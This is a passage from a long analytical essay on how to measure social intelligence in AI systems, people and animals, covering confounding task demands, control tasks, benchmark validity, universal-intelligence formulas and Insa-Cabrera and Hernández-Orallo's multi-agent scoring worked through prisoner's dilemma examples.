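One objection to the first premise is that the agent may not need to do anything visible. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes Scott Routley, a Canadian whom people assumed to be in a vegetative state until brain scans showed him answering yes-or-no questions through mental imagery. Similarly, a researcher can read the probabilities that a language model gives to different continuations of a text without having it write an answer. A tester can therefore make the response very small, but still has to present the test. Routley had to hear and understand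 the questions, and the model has to process the text.

A more serious objection to the second premise is that the extra demands belong to the interface and not to the task. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think of a universal test as one abstract task with an unlimited number of possible interfaces, each suited to a different kind of subject. Kate Allatt, for example, who was completely paralysed by locked-in syndrome, could spell out words by blinking. A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any, but it can still affect scores. People would typically score much better on an exercise shown as a picture than on the same exercise shown as a string of characters, although both contain the same information.

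This objection holds for motor control and for much of language, but not for memory. Suppose a card player has to use six earlier rounds to work out what a rival believes. With a written record of those rounds, the player wouldn't need to remember them but would need to search the record. A note stating what the rival believes would remove that demand too, but it would give away the answer. An interface that picks out all the relevant information for the player does part of the social inference.

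The third premise needs a qualification. The score depends on every required ability that some of the agents lack, but a demand that every agent meets easily has no effect on the ranking. A written exam requires reading, for example, but this hardly affects who comes top among fluent readers with plenty of time. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept that some contamination is very hard to avoid, and aim for tests in which the other abilities are minor or can be taken for granted. The qualification helps when comparing recent language models on a short story, since all of them can read it. It helps much less when comparing people, apes and robots, because a tester can take few abilities for granted across all three.

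The conclusion matters because we often want to know how an agent will do when the demands change, and that depends on why it scored low. Notes would help a negotiator with a poor memory, but not one who misreads the other side. Somebody could still accept all three premises and deny that the conclusion matters. If social intelligence is performance among other agents, a negotiator who forgets the last offer is a worse negotiator, and a low score is correct. That view is reasonable if we only want to predict how the same agent will do in similar negotiations.

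### Two agents with the same score

Suppose that a task requires an agent to remember what several people said and to infer what one of them wants. The agent succeeds only if it does both. If the two are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other, the probabilities multiply:

task score = probability of correct inference × probability of correct memory

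| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Social inference | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Task score | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A understands people far better than B, but nobody could tell from the task scores. A control task can separate them. The tester shows the same scenes and asks only who said what, which gives A a control score of 0.5 and B a control score of 0.9. Dividing the task score by the control score then recovers social inference:

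A: 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9

B: 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5

The division makes the result less precise. With 100 trials of each task, A's raw score of 0.45 has a margin of error of about 0.10, while its estimated social ability of 0.9 has a margin of about 0.26. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish A from B, but not from an agent with a social ability of 0.7.

The method can also fail if the skills interact. Agent C scores 0.9 for both social inference and memory when it uses them separately, but inferring other people's wishes interferes with its memory, which falls to 0.6 when a task requires both. Its task score is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Dividing that by its control score of 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.6 for social inference, well below the actual 0.9.

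Agent D has the opposite problem. Its memory is 0.5 in the control task, but rises to 0.8 when it thinks about people's motives, because the motives help it recall what they said. If its social inference is also 0.9, its task score is 0.72, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 1.44. No probability can exceed 1, so the tester will notice that something is wrong, whereas C's result of 0.6 looks ordinary.

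Even if neither skill affects the other, the division can fail because some scenes are harder than others both to remember and to understand. Suppose an agent remembers and understands everything in half of the scenes and nothing in the other half. It scores 0.5 on both the task and the control, so the division gives a perfect 1, although the agent's social inferences were correct only half the time.

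A partial check is to use scenes of different lengths. If A's memory is 0.8 for short scenes and 0.5 for long ones, its task scores should be 0.72 and 0.45, and dividing each task score by the matching memory score gives 0.9 both times. If the result changes with scene length, the tester shouldn't trust it.

### Too broad, too narrow or too easy

A test contaminated by other abilities is too broad, but a test can also be too narrow if it leaves out so much of the ability that a specialist can do well. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo illustrate this with Deep Blue, a computer that played chess extremely well but was useless for other problems. Chess would be too narrow a test of social intelligence for this reason, and also too broad because a player's score depends heavily on calculating moves.

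A narrow range of co-players causes the same problem as a narrow range of games. Lions are good at predicting how zebras will move, but may be worse with other prey. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo want enough variety in both environments and co-players that no fixed, built-in strategy is best. Specialists can also do well on intelligence tests for people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that scored relatively well on many IQ tests.

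A third fault is a ceiling, where a test is so easy that nearly everyone gets top marks and it can't rank the best agents. A floor is the reverse, as in the social-learning task on which the chimpanzees averaged 0.10. When a test involves co-players, opponents who are too weak can cause a ceiling, and opponents who are too strong can cause a floor.

A ceiling on the social part of a task is hard to notice if the task also demands another ability. Suppose agents E and F make correct social inferences 98% and 99% of the time, but remember the scene 50% and 90% of the time. Their scores, 0.49 and 0.89, are well below the maximum and far apart, so the test appears to discriminate well, but nearly all of the gap comes from differences in memory.

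Bean and colleagues give some idea of how often designers of language-model benchmarks risk these faults. They started from 46,114 papers at six major conferences and had 29 experts review the benchmarks that qualified. Besides the contested definitions and missing evidence of validity described earlier, they counted the following:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
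| Treats the ability as a combination of several | 61% | A single total can hide which part was weak |
| Scores answers at least partly by exact match | 81% | A correct answer in the wrong form can fail |
| Takes all its items from readily available data | 12% | The items may cover too little |
| Samples at least some items at random | 17% | Random sampling guards against a biased selection |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | Results may not carry over to real use |
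| Compares results with a similar benchmark | 35% | Two tests of one ability should roughly agree |
| Compares results with people's | 32% | A score is hard to interpret without a reference point |

These figures are approximate, partly because the reviewers had to make judgements. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The counts are of risky practices rather than proven faults, and they cover language-model benchmarks in general, not just social ones.

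Bean and colleagues describe how convenient data can make a test narrow. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

### Control tasks and varied demands

Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the skills a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, and adjusting the main score to account for them. If a benchmark requires world knowledge, for example, the tester should measure that knowledge first. If it requires a strict answer format, the tester can allow retries so that a formatting mistake doesn't count as a failure to understand the question.

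The best control for a test of social ability is a task that differs only in its social element. In a well-known false-belief story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look. A matched control could replace Sally with a photograph of the marble in the basket, taken before Anne moved it, and ask where the marble is in the photograph. Both versions require reading, remembering two locations and ignoring the current one, but only the original involves a belief.

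Coricelli and Nagel's guessing game against a random computer was a control of this kind, and so were the rounds in which Riemer and colleagues told a model its partner's next move. These controls are convincing because they keep almost everything else the same. A general test of memory or IQ is a poorer control because it may require a different kind of memory or reasoning than the social task does.

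Another remedy is to keep the target ability fixed and vary the extra demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed this idea from research on children, who can fail a task because they don't understand the question or can't hold back a response. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models are now old and small, and none of the tasks was social, but the design is still useful.

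Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing a model on number patterns and trick questions. An example of a trick question is how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. (The answer is $1.50, not $3.) In one version of the test, the model had to write its own answer. In the other, it only had to give the correct option a higher probability than the wrong ones. To test knowledge of language, they compared asking the model a question, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, with directly measuring the probability it gave to the words or sentences.

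The less demanding method generally gave better results, though its advantage tended to be smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one model on two of the tasks throughout its training, and its ability was detectable earlier with the less demanding method.

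Part of the advantage in the first comparison may come from guessing. A model choosing at random between two options will be correct about half the time, but it will almost never write the correct answer by chance. Guessing can't explain the grammar result, because random guesses would score 50% with both methods.

A tester therefore can't correct for a demand by adding the same number of points to every agent's score, because the same demand lowers weak agents' scores more. The results also support the objection that some demands stop mattering once agents are capable enough, though only for the demands that Hu and Frank varied. A long negotiation or a crowded room may still be hard for a model that easily understands a question.

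### Rating what each item demands

Control tasks require new material for every test. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate existing items on 18 scales, each for a different kind of demand. (This is not the team that built SOTOPIA.) Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

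One scale is for "mind modelling and social cognition":

| Level | What the item requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing social | Solving a Sudoku alone |
| 1 | Noticing or imitating others | Copying the buttons somebody presses on a vending machine |
| 2 | Basic intuition about behaviour | Seeing from a scrunched nose that somebody dislikes the smell of spoiled milk |
| 3 | Attributing a particular mental state | Realising that somebody who keeps checking their watch wants to leave |
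| 4 | Explicit reasoning about mental states | Predicting that Sally will look in the basket |
| 5+ | Combining models of several minds | Leading a negotiation in which each party has different beliefs about the others' intentions |

The Sally story might get 4 on this scale and 0 for quantitative reasoning. With such ratings, a researcher can estimate one ability from a mixed collection of items:

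1. For each level of the chosen scale, keep only the items that don't rate higher than that level on any other scale.
2. Calculate how often the AI system succeeds at each level.
3. Fit a curve to these success rates. The system's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time.

For example, a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers might rate 2 for mind modelling and 4 for logic. The first step excludes the puzzle from the mind-modelling estimate, since an agent that failed it would probably have failed at the logic.

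An ability estimated this way should depend less on the mix of easy and hard items than an average score does. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of one set of science items right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Adding many copies of the hardest items would have lowered its average below 40% but left its estimated ability at 4.3. Researchers can also add harder levels when models reach the top of the scale.

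Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks were too broad, too narrow or both. One set of civil-service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. A program that used the ratings could predict which items a model would get right, which is further evidence that the ratings capture something real. When comparing an item the model got right with one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher probability of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On benchmarks it had not seen in training, it did so about 75% of the time.

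There is less evidence on social ability. Most of the benchmarks did not require mind modelling, and only about 300 items were available for estimating it. On these items, models trained to reason step by step did much better than the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such reasoning may help with theory of mind, but advise caution because there were so few items.

Another reason for caution is that the first step limits the other demands without removing them. An item that rates 4 for mind modelling stays in the set if it also rates 4 for logic, so a model could improve its mind-modelling estimate by getting better at logic. Zhou and colleagues chose this compromise because very few items make only one kind of demand, and using those alone would have badly skewed the selection.

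### Statistical models of latent abilities

A latent ability is one that researchers infer from a pattern of scores instead of observing directly, as in factor analysis of human tests. Inferring it requires no ratings or controls, but it requires scores from many agents on many tests.

Factor analysis has given unstable results for language models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) contrast two such analyses in the supplement to the Nature version of their paper. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and colleagues found a single general factor. The factors depend on which models and tests are analysed, so a new generation of models can change them. Neither analysis found a separate social factor, but this is weak evidence that there isn't one, because a social factor can emerge only if the data include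 several social tests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that larger models do better on so many tests that the main factor extracted from the scores is often just a proxy for size. Statistical models that predict performance from size ignore measurement error, so the abilities they extract fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size influences a set of abilities, and these abilities influence the scores, which also contain error. Using results from a public leaderboard, he found that this model removed the dominant factor that stood in for size and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the size-based approach did.

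The statistical method is an improvement, but it can't correct a fault that all the tests share. If every social test in the collection is a long written story, the "social" factor will include the ability to keep track of long stories. To separate the two abilities, the researcher would still need social tests without long stories and long stories without social questions, which are the control tasks the method seemed to make unnecessary.

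### Isolating social ability or holding the rest constant

A level-5 example from the scale for mind modelling suggests why pure social items are rare. At a dinner party, Jane tells Steve that his girlfriend Abigail wants to leave. Steve doesn't believe it because he thinks Jane is making trouble after she saw Abigail talking to Jane's boyfriend, Andrew. Anyone following this has to remember four people and who said what to whom. Removing some of the people would reduce the demand on memory, but it would also make the problem socially simpler.

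Testing one ability in isolation is more realistic at the lower levels. For example, it takes little memory or calculation to see that somebody who keeps checking their watch wants to leave. But capable people and models will nearly always get such items right, so a test made only of items that isolate one ability probably couldn't distinguish between them.

It therefore makes more sense to hold the other demands constant than to try to remove them. For the dinner party, a tester could use the same story twice, asking first what Steve believes and then who spoke to whom. An agent that does well on the second question but badly on the first probably has trouble with beliefs, not with the length of the story.

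The same demand can be harder for some agents than for others. Remembering six rounds of a game may be trivial for a computer program and very hard for a chimpanzee, so each agent needs its own control score. People, animals and machines may also need different interfaces. If they do, the tester has to show that changing the interface made the control task and the social task easier or harder by the same amount.

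If Wechsler's view holds for the agents being tested, little will be left after these adjustments. The agents could still have social ability, but the test would have detected little of it separate from the skills in the control.

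## Social intelligence as expected performance among other agents

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo start with a formula for social intelligence, which they adapted from a definition of general intelligence that averages an agent's performance over every environment a computer could run. Most of the tests described so far start instead with a task that looks social, and researchers then have to work out what else it measures.

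### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In one of its examples, an agent guesses each round how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is correct. If the coins are fair, the agent's best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

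Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ_μ is the sum over all environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is capped at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program.

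The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would all have to be zero. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

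Deep Blue, the chess computer, gets a very low score, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue fails in far simpler environments. A basic learning program that records which action has earned the most reward in each situation would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a practical test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) developed a way to estimate the score, and acknowledge that building a test from the definition is not straightforward.

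The weights are also open to dispute. K depends on the choice of programming language (or "reference machine"), so the score does too, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a constant number of bits to K, and that this constant should be small for reasonable languages. But even a 10-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

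### Why random environments are rarely social

A sum over all computable environments includes some that contain other agents, because a program can simulate a rival just as it can simulate a maze. But these environments have very little weight. Suppose a maze takes 100 bits to describe, and a rival who learns from the agent's moves takes another 200. The maze with the rival then has 2^(−200) times the weight of the empty maze, which is less than 10^(−60). Randomly sampling environments with these probabilities would almost never produce the one with the rival.

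Insa Cabrera (2016), in *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*, calls it virtually impossible for social behaviour to arise in randomly generated environments. That claim is a little too strong for the simplest social behaviour. "Copy the other player's last move" is a short rule, so a random environment might contain something that follows it. Partners who build up trust, or an opponent who works out what the agent wants, would need much longer programs.

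In an early test of general intelligence, the agent moves around a small set of cells, where two objects called Good and Evil leave positive and negative rewards. Both objects repeat the same randomly generated sequence of moves, which the agent can learn, but there is nobody to outwit or help. People usually scored about the same as fairly simple learning programs, and Insa Cabrera suggests that the test's lack of social behaviour may be one reason.

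The obvious remedy is to put more agents in the cells. Insa-Cabrera had three learning programs work alone at first and then compete for the same rewards.

| Agents in the environment | Steps | Average reward of the learning programs |
|---|---|---|
| One learning program | 10,000 | Approaching 0.5 |
| Three learning programs and one agent that moves at random | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Three learning programs | 100,000 | About 0.1 to 0.2 |

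Some of this drop was inevitable, since rivals have to divide the rewards, but Insa Cabrera attributes the drop mainly to the way the programs learn. Each program keeps a table of how well every action has worked in every situation, and a situation includes where the other agents are. With nine cells, each additional agent multiplies the number of situations by up to nine. Even an agent with no intelligence therefore made the task much harder, because it enlarged the tables the programs had to fill in.

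So the other agents changed the scores but did not make the test a good measure of social intelligence. To control what such a test measures, a tester has to specify the other agents, the environment they play in, and which side each one is on.

### Slots, teams and line-ups

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo first published their definition in 2014. It defines an agent's score in terms of the slots, teams and line-ups introduced earlier. Slots can differ in what they let an agent see and do, as the positions of goalkeeper and striker do.

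Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo introduced teams because they doubted that agents with little social intelligence would form alliances by themselves. In the version of robot soccer they discuss, slots 1 to 5 form one team and slots 6 to 10 the other, while in noughts and crosses each player is a team of one. Agents can't change teams, but they can form alliances with members of other teams.

Because teammates always receive identical rewards, a weak agent can benefit from the others' performance. When Insa Cabrera put agents in the Good and Evil environment in teams of two, the agent that moved at random received good rewards because it shared in what its teammates collected. Two evaluated agents can still be compared if both play with the same range of teammates.

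To evaluate an agent, the tester assigns it one position in the line-up and fills the others with co-players. The same co-player can appear more than once, and an agent can play against a copy of itself.

R_i is the average reward per step that the agent in slot i can expect in the long run. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, so does R_i.

### The formula

The full definition takes a weighted average of R_i three times:

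Υ(π) = Σ_μ w_M(μ) · Σ_i w_S(i, μ) · Σ_l w_L(l) · R_i(μ[l with π in slot i])

It is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Put the evaluated agent π in slot i of environment μ, fill the other slots from line-up l, and find its average reward.
2. Do this for every possible line-up, and average the results using the line-up weights w_L.
3. Do this for every slot, and average using the slot weights w_S.
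4. Do this for every environment, and average using the environment weights w_M.

For example, a tester might want to know how well somebody plays chess with the white pieces against the ten best players in Spain.

| Weight | What it decides | In the chess example |
|---|---|---|
| w_M | Which environments count, and how much | Chess has weight 1 |
| w_S | Which positions count, and how much | White has weight 1, black has 0 |
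| w_L | Which co-players count, and how much | Each of the ten players has weight 1/10 |

If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a player who draws with four of ten opponents and loses to the other six averages −0.6. The same player might average close to 1 against ten beginners.

The weights don't have to add up to 1, but it is convenient if they do, because Υ then also lies between −1 and 1. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call the formula a "skeleton" because it doesn't define any particular ability until someone chooses the environments, co-players and weights. Poor choices could make it measure something that isn't social.

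### One slot, or several

If every environment has only one slot, there are no co-players to choose and the formula shrinks to:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ w_M(μ) · R_1(μ[π])

This has the same form as universal intelligence. With weights of 2^(−K(μ)), the main difference is that R is an average reward per step and V is a total. The 2014 formula therefore includes general intelligence as a special case. Insa Cabrera later required every environment to have at least two slots, which excludes solitary tasks but still allows two people solving separate mazes side by side.

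Once the co-players are in place, the evaluated agent sends actions and receives observations and rewards, just as it would in a solitary environment. It can't directly tell whether an obstacle moved because of a rival or because of the rules. If the co-players are computer programs, Legg and Hutter's sum already includes the environment and its co-players as a single environment, though with a tiny weight.

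So the two definitions measure performance in the same kind of situation and differ mainly in how much weight they give each situation. This fits Wechsler's view that social intelligence is general intelligence applied to people, but doesn't prove it, because an agent could do well in the situations that one definition weights heavily and badly in those that the other does.

### Independence assumptions

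In principle, every combination of environment and line-up could have its own weight, but nobody could specify so many. In ten-slot soccer with ten possible co-players, there are a billion ways to fill the nine slots around the evaluated agent. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo simplify the problem with three assumptions:

- A line-up has the same weight in every environment that it fits.
- A co-player has the same weight in every slot.
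- The weight of a line-up is the product of its members' weights.

The tester then needs only ten numbers. Suppose experts have a total weight of 0.8, novices have a total weight of 0.2, and a game has room for two co-players. A pair of experts has weight 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, a pair of novices has weight 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a mixed pair has the remaining 0.32.

These assumptions make it harder to represent some ordinary features of social life. Bridge partners who have practised together for years usually play together, but the product rule weights their pairing as if each had been chosen independently. A specialist goalkeeper gets the same weight in attack as in goal. Every co-player must also be able to act in every environment, which excludes a program that can only play chess unless chess is the only game. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider this restriction an advantage, because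 they want co-players that can cope with different environments. A tester who cares about regular partners could drop the product rule and give each line-up its own weight, since the main formula doesn't depend on that rule.

### From the formula to a finite test

To turn the formula into a test that somebody can finish, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo sample a fixed number of episodes, each with an environment, a slot, a line-up and a limited number of steps. The result is:

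test score = Σ (weight × reward) ÷ Σ weight

Both sums run over the sampled episodes, and the weight of an episode is w_M · w_S · w_L.

The weight of a case is how much it matters to the definition, while its sampling probability is how likely it is to appear in the test. The two can differ. For example, a driving examiner may regard an emergency stop as a small part of driving but include one in every test because it reveals a lot in a few seconds. The examiner may also choose varied roads, since five similar ones would mostly repeat the same information. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore assign probabilities to whole sets of episodes, so that a tester can favour varied sets.

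They also say that the probabilities may equal the weights, so that the score quickly approaches the true value. With the formula above, that can go wrong. Suppose an agent averages 0.6 against co-player A, which has weight 0.8, and −0.4 against co-player B, which has weight 0.2. Its true score is:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.40

If the tester draws A in 80% of many episodes and B in 20%, and then multiplies by the weights again, A counts too heavily:

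(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 × (−0.4)) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.54

More episodes won't correct this error, because it is a bias and not random scatter. The tester can avoid it by drawing A and B equally often, or by dividing each weight by the probability of drawing that case. (If nothing in the game is random, the test never repeats a case, so the error disappears once it has covered them all.)

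### Three players in a prisoner's dilemma

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much the score depends on the co-players. The rewards are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each player gets 1/3 if both cooperate and −1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets −1.

In this example, agent C always cooperates, agent D always defects, and agent T plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. The game is the same from both slots, so the slot weights make no difference. The table shows each agent's long-run average reward against each co-player, and its score when all three co-players have equal weight.

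| Evaluated agent | Against C | Against D | Against T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1/3 | −1 | 1/3 | −1/9 |
| D | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/9 |
| T | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

When D meets T, D exploits T in the first round and both defect in every round after that, so the first round has no effect on the long-run average.

D and T tie for first place, but only because the weights are equal. With weights w_C, w_D and w_T that add up to 1, their scores are:

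Υ(D) = w_C − w_D/3 − w_T/3

Υ(T) = w_C/3 − w_D/3 + w_T/3

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

Υ(D) − Υ(T) = (2/3)(w_C − w_T)

The weight of D cancels out because both agents earn −1/3 against it. D scores higher if unconditional cooperators have more weight than tit-for-tat players, and T scores higher if they have less.

| Weights of C, D and T | C scores | D scores | T scores |
|---|---|---|---|
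| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.20 |

D falls from first place to last without any change in its behaviour. T never scores below C, whatever the weights, because it does as well as C does against C and T, and loses less to D.

The length of the test matters too. In a ten-round game, the first round makes up a tenth of the average, so D's gain from exploiting T and T's resulting loss still affect their scores. With equal weights, D scores 0.16 and T 0.09. D's lead is 2/(3K) for a game of K rounds, so it shrinks as the game gets longer but never reaches zero. A tester who stopped after ten rounds would rank D above T, although they are equal under the definition.

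Such dependence is a fault only if we expect social intelligence to be a fixed property of the agent. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo don't, and call it relative to the other agents and the environments. On their view, a score without a stated population is incomplete, much like a speed without a frame of reference. (Choosing the population is a problem of its own.)

### Should a successful exploiter get a high score?

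With 60% unconditional cooperators, D is the most socially intelligent of the three agents by this definition, even though it succeeds by exploiting agents that cooperate with it. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept such results because they measure performance, not sociability.

There is a good case for separating social intelligence from sociability. We normally distinguish people's abilities from how they choose to use them, so lying doesn't make a gifted liar a worse judge of character. A test of whether an agent could manipulate people should give a skilled manipulator a high score, even if it is unkind. A test of sociability would also need a list of approved traits, and these differ between cultures and species.

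A stronger objection to D's high score than one based on kindness is that D doesn't observe its co-players. It does well because its only move happens to suit this population. High performance in a few settings is therefore poor evidence that an agent understands other agents.

Legg and Hutter make a similar point about luck. A man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. On the thirteenth note, any sensible person will say yes, but this time he shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing actions that are likely to succeed, so they average performance over many environments. Averaging also solves the problem with D. If the test also includes games in which partners have to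 coordinate, or co-players that abandon anyone who cheats them, always defecting will no longer score well.

The formula also favours exploiters in how it assigns co-players. The line-up weights don't depend on the evaluated agent, so D meets trusting partners as often as T does. In ordinary life, people warn one another about cheats and avoid them. The formula doesn't include this by default, but a tester can add it by using an environment where agents choose their partners and hear about one another's past behaviour.

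### Measuring what everybody gains

Another approach also counts the co-players' rewards. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes social intelligence as the ability of groups to cooperate effectively to solve their problems. It calls for AI research to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. It distinguishes an individual perspective, concerned with one agent's goals, from a planner perspective, concerned with the welfare of a population. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's formula fits the individual perspective.

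For the three agents, with equal weights, the two perspectives give very different results.

| Evaluated agent | Own reward | Co-player's reward | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| D | 1/9 | −5/9 | −2/9 |
| T | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

D and T earn the same, but D's co-players do very badly and T's do fairly well. Υ alone doesn't show this difference, which would matter to anyone deciding which of the two to work with.

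The joint average also produces an odd ranking, with C first. C lets D exploit it in every round, but this doesn't lower the joint average because D gains exactly what C loses. T scores lower than C because it answers D's defections with its own, which leaves both players with −1/3. Yet punishment like this can help sustain cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues note that successful cooperation often depends on some form of coercion, such as punishing people who break the rules. A welfare measure could reflect this benefit only if some of the co-players learned from punishment, and D never does.

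Measuring joint welfare also requires deciding whose welfare to include, just as Υ requires a decision about co-players. Dafoe and colleagues point out that criminals can cooperate with one another and that firms can collude to fix prices. Both groups may raise their joint reward while harming outsiders.

In a zero-sum game, joint welfare is always zero, so it is useless as a score. Partly for this reason, *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which measures cooperative capabilities by how much social welfare the players achieve, changes the rules of the board game Diplomacy. Pure conflict is unusual, so this change is less restrictive than it might seem. Dafoe and colleagues report that, of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority involve some common interest. Still, AI researchers have paid a lot of attention to games of pure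 conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. A tester who filled M with these games would mostly measure competitive ability.

### Teams as a compromise

The performance formula can include joint welfare without changing its form. Insa Cabrera calculates a team's reward as the average of what its members would have earned individually. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma belong to one team, each receives the average of the two rewards, and the last column of the table above gives the evaluated agents' scores. C then ranks first, as it should in a game where the players share all rewards. So part of the dispute about welfare is about which environments to include.

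Insa Cabrera tested the effect of teams in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Apart from an agent that acted at random, the players were four copies of one learning program that differed only in what they tried to increase:

- the selfish agent, its own individual reward
- the communal agent, its team's reward
- the merciful agent, the lowest individual reward in its team
- the harmful agent, the difference between its own reward and the total earned by other teams

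Each agent's score was its average over all slots and line-ups, with equal weights. When all three players were on one team, the communal and merciful agents did far better than the selfish and harmful ones, which did worse than the random agent. The difference was smaller with two players against one, and it nearly disappeared with three separate players.

Some of this convergence was inevitable, because an agent alone in its team has the same goal whether it tries to increase its own reward, its team's reward or the lowest reward in its team. Three of the four learning agents were therefore identical in the last condition, and only the harmful agent's result was informative.

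The pattern also did not hold in the Good and Evil environment. With three agents on one team, the selfish and harmful agents learned faster than the communal and merciful ones. Insa Cabrera explains that the faster learners could ignore the other agents' rewards, while the team-minded agents had to work out which part of a shared reward came from their own actions. The merciful agent also wasted effort trying to help a random teammate that couldn't use the help. Sharing rewards gives the players the same interests, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent that cares about its team will do better.

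Performance still seems the better basis for measuring one agent's ability, because a welfare measure can reward an agent for letting others exploit it. But a tester should report the co-players' rewards next to the agent's own. They take no extra effort to record, and they distinguish D from T when Υ can't.

### Other definitions since 2014

Several later accounts define social intelligence without a formula of this kind. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (2024) lists six competencies: social perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning, creativity and interaction. Five come from psychological research on people, including the work of Weis and Süß. Scoring an agent on each competency can show where it is weak, which a single number can't. But someone still has to decide how to measure and weight each competency, and only interaction clearly requires a co-player.

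*Socially-Minded Intelligence* (2024) objects that researchers in psychology and AI have tended to study individuals or groups, but not how each affects the other. Research on collective intelligence can show that one group is smarter than another without showing whether belonging to it helps members reach their own goals. Υ has the opposite gap because it reflects how co-players affect the evaluated agent's performance, but not what the agent does for them, unless they share a team.

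These accounts have not produced a common definition. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a literature review, still describes the notion of social intelligence in AI as fragmented and inconsistently defined.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) treats social intelligence as something ordinary people perceive in an agent. It notes that an agent can do well on a benchmark without seeming socially intelligent to its users, and that users may see social abilities in an agent that does poorly. Under Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition, these impressions count only if they change how people treat the agent and, as a result, the rewards it receives.

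## Which other agents belong in the test

A simple learning program matched a group of university staff and PhD students on a test of general intelligence. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave 20 people the Good and Evil test from the previous section, and gave the same exercises to Q-learning, one of the learning programs described there. Each test had seven exercises, with three to nine cells and 350 moves in all. Rewards can't exceed 1, and an agent that moves at random averages 0. Q-learning averaged 0.26 and the people averaged 0.24.

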